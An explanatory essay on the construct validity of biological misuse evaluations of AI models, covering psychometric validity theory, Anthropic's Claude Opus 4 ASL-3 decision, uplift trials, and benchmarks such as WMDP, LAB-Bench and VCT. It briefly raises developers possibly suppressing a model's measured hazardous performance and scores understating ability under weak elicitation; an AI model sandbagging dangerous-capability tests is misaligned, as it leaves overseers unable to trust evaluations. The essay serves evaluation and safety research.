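# Construct Validity of Dual-Use Biological AI Evaluations, and Why They Go Out of Date

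## Biological misuse evaluations and the idea of construct validity

A biological misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system could help someone cause harm with biology. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests before a model is released. The abilities they test are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for legitimate biology or to cause harm. A model that can explain why a cell culture failed is useful to a vaccine laboratory and possibly to an attacker. Evaluators cannot wait to see whether harm follows, so they give the model a substitute task, score its performance, and have to decide what the score means. Psychologists use the word "construct" for an ability that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is how far the evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of the construct that the test's makers have in mind.

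Evaluation scores help developers decide when a model needs closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. Many developers publish safety frameworks that define the levels of ability that call for these measures, known as capability thresholds. In a 2025 brief on biosafety thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described these frameworks as an essential tool but acknowledged that thresholds for biological risk can be hard to set and evaluate. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers should fix both the threshold and the response to it in advance. Possible responses include leaving hazardous data out of training, removing knowledge from a trained model, and giving access only to approved users.

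Thresholds differ in how directly a test can measure them. Pannu and colleagues quote two that were current when they wrote. Anthropic's was a 25% margin in accuracy on a set of advanced bioweapon-relevant questions, compared with using Google alone, so a question set can determine whether a model has crossed it. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "critical" level was to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. Because this threshold concerns what people could achieve in the world, applying question-set results to it requires further assumptions.

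Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for general capabilities, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic, rather than working from lists of named pathogens, which miss new technology and can give false comfort. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes the approach of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds many of these tests. Each evaluation targets one specific capability, and a suite of evaluations covers the capabilities relevant to one route to harm. If the route of concern changes, evaluators can recombine the evaluations.

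### The kinds of evaluation in use

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published a taxonomy that sorts biological safety evaluations by method and domain. Method matters more here because it largely determines what we can conclude from a score.

Question-and-answer benchmarks are the most familiar kind of evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, which evaluators run in the same way on many models. The model answers written questions, and its score is the percentage it gets correct. Evaluators often compare that score with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same items. Some benchmarks test knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Others, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, describe a laboratory problem for the model to troubleshoot. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that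 developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. The running cost can still be significant when a model uses a lot of computing time on each answer.

Agent tasks give the model a goal and tools such as a programming environment or scientific software. The model produces work such as a script or a plan for an experiment, which a program or a specialist then checks. One of the suites that Cai describes has agents write scripts and protocols for single biological tasks, and SecureBio's team tested some of the protocols in a laboratory. Another suite tests whether a model can operate specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. SecureBio's cost range does not separate agent tasks from question sets. Agent tasks are probably towards the upper end, since someone has to build the working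 environment, and a laboratory check costs extra.

In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists question a model over many turns to look for rare or worrying knowledge, and produce transcripts and a written judgement. They can follow up a half-answer, which is not possible with a fixed question set, but two specialists may judge the same conversation differently. Pannu and colleagues count standardisation as an advantage of question and task sets over methods that rely heavily on human judgement. The main cost of probing is specialists' time, which evaluators have to pay for again with each model they probe.

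Human uplift studies randomly assign participants to do the same task with or without an AI system, usually with the internet as the comparison. Uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do. The most demanding studies take place in a wet lab, where participants handle physical materials, whereas the other methods described so far run mostly in silico (on a computer). SecureBio estimates that a well-powered study, one with enough participants to detect a realistic effect, costs millions of dollars. By its count, only one trial so far, run by the organisation Active Site, has been large enough.

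All four methods suit language models. A biological AI model, which learns from biological data such as genetic sequences or protein structures, needs different tests because most such models cannot answer questions in English. Evaluators give it a computational task and score its predictions or designs. Pannu and colleagues report that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, repurposed an existing protein-prediction benchmark for their biosecurity evaluation. Such a score measures how well predictions match existing data. Finding out whether a newly designed sequence works requires a laboratory test, and making a dangerous design for that test would itself risk an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, in which a harmless task stands in for the hazardous one. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the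 computing needed to evaluate large biological models as substantial but gives no figure.

SecureBio ranks these methods in a hierarchy of evidence. Arguments from first principles are the lowest tier; they got the field started and persuaded funders, but they do little to convince sceptics. Next come in silico evaluations, then wet-lab uplift studies, and actual incidents or near-misses would be the strongest evidence. SecureBio compares evaluations to the in vitro stage of drug development, which sits between reasoning about mechanisms and a full clinical trial. The comparison is fair on cost but overstates the validity of evaluations. Drug developers can check laboratory results against patient outcomes for many past compounds, whereas SecureBio itself concedes that the link between evaluation scores and potential for harm is "poorly understood".

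### Where the concept comes from

Psychologists met the same difficulty when they tried to measure traits such as anxiety. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's main innovation, construct validity, at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". They say construct validation is necessary whenever no single outcome and no defined body of content is an entirely adequate standard for the quality being measured.

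Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test X whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what X measures. Claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety does, because X might measure academic ambition instead. The investigator therefore gathers more results, and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. This pattern fits anxiety and counts against ambition. None of these correlations proves the anxiety interpretation, but it gains support as its predictions come true and rival explanations fail. Cronbach and Meehl also caution that when two tests that should agree do not, either test may be at fault, or the idea of the construct may be wrong.

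Several narrower kinds of evidence inform this judgement. Content validity is how fully the test items cover the domain of interest. A test of laboratory troubleshooting would lack it if every item concerned the same technique. Criterion validity is agreement between test scores and a separately measured outcome, as when models that score higher on troubleshooting questions also help novices do better at a harmless laboratory task. Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct, so a question set and an agent task that both test experimental planning should rank models in a similar order. Discriminant validity is the absence of close agreement with tests of different constructs. If virology scores closely track mathematics scores, they may reflect general ability and little specific to virology.

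These checks can show that a convenient measure, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, is a poor guide to its biological risk. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that, on a benchmark called SPIKE-Bench, refusals were a poor predictor of the functional-risk scores of protein sequences that language models generated. Refusal reflects a model's safeguards, so the underlying ability needs to be measured separately.

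By the 1990s Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, was arguing that the profession had overemphasized the separate types of validity. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as one concept, an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Content evidence, criterion evidence and evidence about the consequences of using the test all contribute to that judgement. The two threats he names are construct underrepresentation, in which a test covers too little of the construct, and construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Both are present in every test to some degree.

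Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge that requires so much reading that poor readers score lower than their knowledge warrants. A language model can similarly lose marks by refusing a question it could have answered or by putting a right answer in the wrong format. Irrelevant easiness arises when the wording of an item gives the answer away, or when some test-takers have seen the material before. A model can gain the same advantage if its training data contained the test questions.

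Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the claim being made from the scores. Programming skill is irrelevant to a test of biological knowledge but relevant to a test of whether a model can run biological design software. Messick also warns that realistic simulations are especially prone to irrelevant variance because their rich context supplies extra clues. Scores on an agent task may partly depend on such clues, even if the task looks more like real laboratory work than a multiple-choice question does.

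Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that people validate a proposed interpretation or use of a test score, rather than the test or the score itself. They do this by writing out every inference and assumption between the test responses and the conclusion, then asking how plausible each one is. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. The claim "This model answers most written questions about virology methods correctly" needs little beyond good items and honest scoring. The claim "This model would help a novice succeed in a laboratory" could rest on the same score, but it also assumes that written answers carry over to work at the bench, that a novice would know what to ask, and that the novice could act on the reply. Kane adds that support for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use. For example, a developer might measure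 virology knowledge well and still be wrong to base release decisions on the score.

### Why misuse evaluation is a hard case

A university can check its entrance exam by comparing students' marks with their later degree results. Biological misuse evaluations cannot be checked this way, because their purpose is to help prevent the outcome they are meant to predict. Even an incident might provide little evidence of whether the evaluations were valid. SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI in this way to be almost capable of an attack already, which would make it hard to show that the AI had made the difference. An investigation could also take years, as it did after the Aum Shinrikyo attacks in Japan and the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States.

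Criterion evidence therefore has to come from stand-ins such as harmless laboratory tasks, which can also be wrong. Cronbach and Meehl recognized that a criterion may be no better than the test it is supposed to check. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, but they later came to trust it more than touch. An uplift trial could miss a real effect if it had too few participants or if its comparison group secretly used AI. SecureBio warns that readers might then conclude there is "no risk" when the trial's design could not detect it.

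Secrecy makes checking even harder, because outside researchers can examine little of a test whose items are private. The more closely a test follows a real route to harm, the stronger the case for keeping its items private, and Pannu and colleagues note that some companies have withheld the content of their biosecurity evaluations for this reason. They propose secure infrastructure through which developers could share evaluations with one another and with governments, and SecureBio suggests private access for third-party auditors. Either arrangement would let a few more people check a test, but far fewer than can examine a public one.

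The two possible errors also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A false alarm burdens a harmless model with safeguards, while a missed danger may give a harmful ability to anyone who wants it. To see how this affects the standard of proof, let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability despite a poor score, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from unnecessary safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and a developer would have to be more than 99% sure that the ability was absent before leaving the safeguards off. The ratio of 99 is only an illustration. Nobody has a good estimate of the real one, but SecureBio judges the harm from a miss to be "much, much higher" than that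 from a false alarm.

This matters most for the rule-out, the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it did badly on a test. A rule-out is no more reliable than the elicitation behind it, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and extra training evaluators use to try to bring out what a model can do. SecureBio treats most scores as lower bounds, since a determined user with time and money could probably get more out of the model than a standard test run does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* goes further and holds that evaluations cannot prove a complete absence of hazardous capability. Messick's two kinds of irrelevant variance therefore have very different consequences. Irrelevant easiness inflates a score and tends to produce false alarms, while irrelevant difficulty lowers it and can hide a dangerous ability.

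Incentives may also lead developers to understate hazardous capabilities. Developers usually benefit from high benchmark scores, but not when a high score on a hazardous test brings restrictions. SecureBio finds it easy to imagine a company suppressing a model's performance while the underlying ability grows. False alarms can also do harm, by restricting useful models. Pannu and colleagues stress the benefits of biological AI and want restrictions limited to the capabilities with the gravest consequences.

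Finally, AI models change faster than human test-takers. Psychologists can spend years validating a test because next year's applicants will be much like this year's. AI developers release new models every few months, and evidence about how one generation arrives at its answers may not hold for the next. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage a wet-lab uplift study once a year, which is too slow to cover each release. Question sets can be run quickly enough, but they become less useful as models improve. Cai reported in December 2025 that models had passed human experts on many biological evaluations within two years and that many of the tests were close to saturation, the point at which scores are too near the maximum to distinguish one model from another. Messick called validity "an evolving property" because the meaning of a score might not hold across groups and settings. This concern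 applies to AI models because each release changes the group being tested.

### How often developers of benchmarks check validity

The best evidence on current practice covers language-model benchmarks in general. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The search began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The team then compared a language model's screening decisions with human labels on a sample of 50, and used the model to remove the clearly unsuitable articles, which left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those, selected the final 445 and coded each one using the same set of questions. For 46 articles, two reviewers did the coding independently.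 Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages below involve a fair amount of judgement.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
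| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. The 16.0% is more worrying for anyone who works with thresholds. On a test of 100 independent items, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. A developer who reports only that score against an expert baseline of 45% has not shown that the model is better than the experts.

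Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define the phenomenon precisely, keep other skills out of the measurement, sample items that represent the domain, and report uncertainty. They also ask for checks on reused and leaked data, an analysis of models' errors, and an explicit argument linking the task to the claim, which is close to what Kane asks of any test.

Their sample is less informative about biology than its size suggests. They acknowledge that it may miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those that appear in specialist venues, and many biological misuse evaluations fall into one of these groups. Private evaluations could be better or worse validated than the average conference benchmark, and outsiders mostly cannot tell which. There is no comparable count for biosecurity itself. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says only that construct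 validity is "often unestablished", because accuracy on written or in silico tasks may not predict how well someone would carry out a whole piece of laboratory work.

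## Stating what a score is meant to show

Validating a biological misuse evaluation should begin with writing down what its scores are supposed to show. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, recommends stating four things before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability: the intended interpretation, the population it applies to, how evaluators run the test, and the decision the score will inform. Consistent scores don't remove the need for these statements, because a test can give the same result every time and still cover little of the construct.

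*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording for stating what a score is meant to show. Its example concerns a small group of people with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. It assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many such groups, so a model that gave accessible, PhD-level advice on those techniques would be a concern. The sample text links a virology troubleshooting benchmark to this concern and acknowledges that the benchmark does not specifically include pathogens with a history of use as weapons. Because the reasoning is written out, readers who disagree can point to the assumption they reject.

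### From answers to a decision

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, defines the framework's four inferences. Scoring turns what a test-taker did into a mark. Generalisation treats the mark as a sign of performance across similar test tasks, and extrapolation treats it as a sign of performance outside the test. The last inference uses the result to make a decision. For biological misuse, it helps to split extrapolation into two steps, since a model's ability must first help a person, who must then succeed in the real world.

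| Link | What it assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | Marks reflect the quality of the answers | Checked answer keys, trained markers who agree with one another, counts of refusals and formatting errors |
| Generalisation: from the score to ability across similar tasks | Other items of the same kind would give a similar result | A sampling plan for the items, enough items, repeated runs, error bars |
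| Assistance: from ability to help for a person | Users know what to ask and can act on the reply | Trials that compare people using the model with people using only the internet |
| Real-world success: from help to a completed attack | Better plans or answers lead to success despite practical obstacles | Harmless laboratory trials, past cases, expert estimates for steps that nobody can test |
| Decision: from success to safeguards | The added risk justifies the cost of the safeguards | A threshold with published reasons, and estimates of the harm from each kind of error |

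Educational testing has standard kinds of evidence for scoring and generalisation. *Validation of educational assessments* lists rater training, sampling strategy and agreement between raters among the usual checks. The later links are harder to support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to machine learning, notes that uncertainty about each assumption carries over to the conclusion.

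Some developers of AI tests write out the whole argument. *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for rating the maturity of AI agents, sets out all four of Kane's inferences but claims evidence for only parts of two of them, scoring and generalisation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a more worrying case, where a score depends on a chain of proxies, each of which the benchmark's makers assumed without justifying it.

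### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It published enough for outsiders to follow most of the reasoning behind that decision.

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its earlier models ran under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 adds classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the relevant capability threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic science backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that company policy also requires stronger safeguards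 when Anthropic has not yet established that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold.

In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the release, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out from rule-in evaluations. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it sets a higher bar and usually involves a human trial. Most of Anthropic's evaluations were rule-outs. The results below are for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time under ASL-2.

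| Evaluation | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8× uplift acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2, passed within five attempts | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
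| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

These results are mixed. Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on one virology task but fell well short on the weapons questions, where it did slightly worse than an earlier Claude model. Sonnet 4 scored above the rule-out threshold on both virology tasks, in a range that Anthropic said required further evaluation, but Anthropic still judged it to be below ASL-3. The company evidently weighed the results together, but it did not publish a rule for combining them.

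Problems can arise even at the scoring link. Anthropic considered the 33 weapons questions unreliable because people had marked them by hand. The virology scores count the best of several attempts, which can make them much higher than the success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 22.5% success rate per attempt would give a 72% chance of at least one success in five. The higher figure is fair if the claim is about people who can recognise a successful attempt, but a novice who cannot tell the attempts apart would succeed at a rate closer to 22.5%.

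Evidence for the assistance link came mainly from the planning trial. Participants, in groups of 8–10, each had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every plan still contained at least one critical failure. The Opus 4 group's average was 2.53 times the internet group's, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had described as acceptable, but Anthropic concluded that the result was close enough to its threshold that it could not rule out ASL-3.

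That caution is reasonable because the trial was too small to distinguish a result just below the threshold from one just above it. If the internet group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have reached the 2.8× threshold. Anthropic reports the internet group's average as 25% ± 13 points. If the 13 points are a standard deviation, the standard error with 8–10 people is more than 4 points, so a shift of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

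### The unexplained multipliers

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed the published biological evaluations of eight developers for Epoch AI, a research organisation. They could not tell where Anthropic's uplift thresholds came from. The internet group scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would require a score of 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%, and the system card does not give the range of possible scores.

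On a scale that stops at 100%, the largest possible ratio is one divided by the comparison group's score. A group averaging 25% allows at most 4×, and one averaging 40% allows at most 2.5×. A threshold expressed as a ratio gets harder to reach as the comparison group improves, even if people using the model write perfect plans.

Anthropic also gives 0.8 as the "raw uplift" that would create significant added risk. Ho and Berg suggest that raw uplift may mean the gain divided by the assisted group's score. On that definition, 0.8 equals a fivefold uplift, since (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. Opus 4 reached about 0.6. If raw uplift were the difference between the two groups' scores, the assisted group would have to score 105% to reach 0.8.

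Another possible explanation is that the multipliers originally referred to the chance of success in the world. Anthropic attributes them to a "threat analysis" and says it adopted a similar threshold for the written trial to be conservative, despite such trials being much weaker proxies for real scenarios. If the chance of success were 1%, it could increase fivefold. Using the same multipliers for marks on a written plan assumes that marks rise in proportion to the chance of success. The trial gives reason to doubt this, since a plan can score 63% for its good parts and still fail because of one critical error.

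### Why Anthropic acted without a clear result

Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, which it did not publish. Deloitte's specialists, who questioned the models over three days, found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. They also found errors that would have kept many actors from succeeding.

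The policy let Anthropic act on this mixed evidence because the test was whether the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic did not have to make the much stronger claim that Opus 4 would enable a novice to build a weapon. It described the safeguards as precautionary and said it might remove them if later work showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. That September, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defended the written trial as evidence that such help was plausible but called it an imperfect proxy.

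The stated claim also shaped the safeguards. Experts told Anthropic that most of the risk came from help with long processes involving repeated interactions, so the company aimed its new measures at preventing extended assistance rather than blocking every commonly available fact.

Ho and Berg largely agreed with the decision. They found that existing evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. But they thought this was mostly because the evaluations revealed so little, and that the available results made the risk plausible. In their view, a low benchmark score is a good sign that a model adds minimal risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. This supports using benchmarks to rule out significant risk, provided that elicitation is adequate. Once models score well, developers need other evidence to learn how dangerous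 they are.

Outsiders could say much less about the other developers. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said publicly whether they had run biological risk evaluations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published some results but no thresholds for individual evaluations. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. For the other six, the public could inspect no recent trial of whether the model's ability translated into help for a person.

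### Hands-on skill and infrastructure

People who doubt that language models add much to biological risk mostly object to the real-world link. Ho and Berg discuss two of their arguments, one of which concerns somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people develop by doing laboratory work and cannot easily put into words. Neither a question set nor a trial of written plans tests this skill.

Ho and Berg reply that expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other obstacles. They also point out that some tacit knowledge is not physical. Anthropic gives the example of steps that experienced scientists know but leave out of written protocols. A model that does well on questions about such knowledge should therefore shift a sceptic's view somewhat. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks hands-on skill settles the matter, but it does not show how often a novice would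 fail for lack of that skill. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge is important, though some thought people had overstated it as a barrier. Laboratory trials can test this disagreement directly.

The other argument, made by virologists, is that well-equipped laboratories are expensive to assemble and operate, and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Ho and Berg found that existing evaluations tested the ability to acquire one marginally at best. Participants in a trial might earn marks for a plan to gain access to facilities, but carrying out the plan is very different from writing it. Ho and Berg answer that quite a lot of people already have access to such facilities, and that an attacker might not need them.

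The point about existing access changes whom the claim is about. People who work in a suitable laboratory usually have training too, so a comparison group of novices would not represent them. They would be more likely to succeed without a model, and a model might help them more or less than it helps a beginner. A developer who relies on this reply should write a separate claim for trained insiders and test it with people with that background.

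Ho and Berg recognise that physical tests are difficult to run regularly and that sceptics may be asking for too much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends analysing the whole process, including access to materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, instead of concentrating on a model's knowledge. An evaluator who does not test every obstacle can still follow that advice by listing the untested ones and stating what they assumed about each in reaching their conclusion.

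### What WMDP, LAB-Bench and VCT cover

The three benchmarks that Ho and Berg found most often in developers' reports each cover a small part of this process. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) offers a useful check on content validity, which is whether a test samples only the behaviour that is easiest to score automatically.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg compare many of them to science quiz questions. They suggest this is because the benchmark was meant to help researchers develop ways of making a model "unlearn" hazardous information. A test of textbook knowledge suits that purpose because it can show whether the knowledge is gone, but it is much weaker evidence of laboratory ability.

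LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model could be a useful assistant in biological research. The parts that Anthropic used cover interpreting figures, understanding protocols, manipulating DNA sequences and planning molecular cloning. FutureHouse did not design them to measure dangerous abilities. For the protocol questions, FutureHouse put artificial errors into published protocols and asked the model to find them. Ho and Berg question how closely these errors resemble real mistakes, and note that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

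The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, tests whether models can troubleshoot complex virology experiments. Its questions, which often include images, draw on practical knowledge meant to be impossible to find online. In the version its makers recommend, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, though they are sceptical of inferring uplift from such questions. Anthropic called the test saturated because its models had passed the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was still far from perfect.

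| Benchmark | What it samples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge in textbook form | Open-ended problems, laboratory troubleshooting, hands-on work |
| LAB-Bench (the four parts) | General research skills with figures, protocols and DNA sequences | Specifically dual-use abilities, naturally occurring errors, hands-on work |
| VCT | Practical virology knowledge and troubleshooting | Other branches of biology, long plans, access to facilities, hands-on work |

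None of the three shows how much better a person does with the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) notes that GPT-4 answered 60–75% of WMDP questions correctly at a time when trials of a range of models found no significant uplift over the internet alone. A fairly good WMDP score can therefore occur alongside no detectable improvement in what people can do. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results do not rule out uplift from current models.

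Tests can cover every stage of creating a biological threat and still omit some of what each stage requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its tests as spanning five stages, from ideation to release, and measuring whether a model helps with "acquiring critical and sensitive information" at each one. Such tests could leave hands-on skill and access to facilities untested at all five stages.

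### Deriving questions from a threat model

Most benchmark makers start from a subject and write questions about it. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, start from the activities an attacker would have to carry out and work down to the questions. They criticise earlier benchmarks, including WMDP, for using unconnected questions, ignoring differences between attackers, and leaving out parts of an attack that are not strictly biological.

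They illustrate the first problem with two imaginary models that each answer 100 questions, divided into ten sets that measure different aspects of risk. One model gets four right in every set and scores 40. The other gets everything right in five sets and nothing in the rest, and scores 50. The totals alone cannot establish which model is more dangerous, because that depends on which five sets the second model answered and whether an attacker could succeed without help on the other five.

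The first version of the framework covers only bacterial threats. Ten biosecurity specialists helped divide the process into 9 broad categories and 27 smaller elements, then identified 117 tasks within them. For each task, they recorded whether it was essential or merely helpful, and whether it depended on the attacker's aims or chosen route. They focused on requirements likely to stay the same for at least five years. Ackerman and colleagues published the categories and elements but restricted the full task list to vetted users because it could serve as a blueprint.

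Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote questions that an attacker might ask. The researchers included non-specialists because a novice may phrase a problem differently from an expert, or ask about something an expert would take for granted. Each task went to at least three writers. The writers produced 2,991 questions, which the researchers reduced to 1,361 by removing duplicates, general questions about terrorism and questions that were easy to answer without AI. The largest category has 279 questions and the smallest has 30, so an average over all questions gives the categories very unequal weight.

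This method makes gaps easier to find, since anyone with access can trace a question back to a task and see which tasks have few questions. It cannot guarantee that the task list is complete, because an attacker might find a route that none of the specialists considered. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark developers have not, to their knowledge, planned or carried out a biological attack, so they must rely on past cases and reasoning.

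Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, describe a pilot with 1,010 prompts developed from these questions. They took steps to reduce refusals and ran the prompts on an unnamed open-source model, which refused about 8.1% of them. Fifteen specialists then rated the answers on several scales. On scales from 0 to 10, the answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for potential harm, where 10 is the most hazardous.

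The model was often right without giving enough detail to complete a task. About 88% of its answers scored at least 6 for accuracy, compared with 42% for completeness. Only 10% scored at least 6 on all three of accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and 1% scored at least 8 on all three. Ackerman and colleagues concluded that the model posed a relatively low risk. A benchmark that marked only whether answers were correct would have made the model seem more dangerous.

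The pilot's broader measure is less dependable. An answer counts if it passes the threshold for potential harm, or the thresholds for both accuracy and completeness. At the lower threshold, the overall figure is 47.6% but the figures for individual categories run from 75.9% to 94.4%, which is impossible because an overall share cannot be lower than the share in every category. The category figures also exceed what the definition allows. In one category, 17.9% of answers passed on harm and 32.9% on completeness, so at most 50.8% could have qualified, yet the reported figure is 90.2%. The category calculation probably omitted the completeness requirement, which would make 47.6% the better estimate.

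The argument for uplift also has a gap. The pilot had no comparison group. Ackerman and colleagues inferred uplift from good answers to prompts that, in earlier work, people could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. This shows that the model supplied something hard to find. Whether a person would have used it successfully is part of the assistance link, and testing that would require a trial with participants.

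### The arithmetic of partial coverage

A benchmark organised by task lets evaluators ask how likely someone is to complete a whole process. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, recommends that tasks correspond to steps in a pathway for this reason. The calculation is simple if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not affect the chance of success at another. The probability of completing all *n* steps is then

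*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Suppose a process has eight steps, and an evaluation of five of them shows that a person using the model has a 0.9 chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the three untested steps have a 0.5 chance each, the chance of completing the whole process is 0.59 × 0.5³, or 0.07. Reporting 0.59 as the chance of completing the whole process would overstate it eightfold.

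The value of 0.5 is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. With a chance of 0.9 at each untested step, the total would be 0.43, and with 0.2 it would be about 0.005. Measuring the five tested steps more precisely would hardly narrow that range, so an evaluator with money for one more study should usually test one of the untested steps.

A developer can still estimate relative uplift from partial coverage if the model makes no difference to the untested steps. Suppose that people without the model have a 0.6 chance at each tested step and the same 0.5 at the others. Their chance of completing the process is about 0.01, compared with 0.07 for people with the model, so the uplift is about 7.6×. The tested steps alone give the same ratio, because the untested steps reduce both groups' chances by the same factor. A safeguard decision also needs some estimate of the absolute risk, which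 the ratio does not give. The risk might have risen from 1% to 7% or from one in a million to 7.6 in a million.

Independence is doubtful because the same person attempts every step, and someone who is careful or well trained will tend to do better at all of them. Ackerman and colleagues raise a similar concern that one underlying ability may determine a model's success on many test questions. Such links raise the chance of completing every step. If half of all people could do all three untested steps and the other half could do none, the chance of completing each step would still be 0.5, but the chance of completing all three would be 0.5 instead of 0.125. The overall chance would then be 0.30, assuming the tested steps remained independent.

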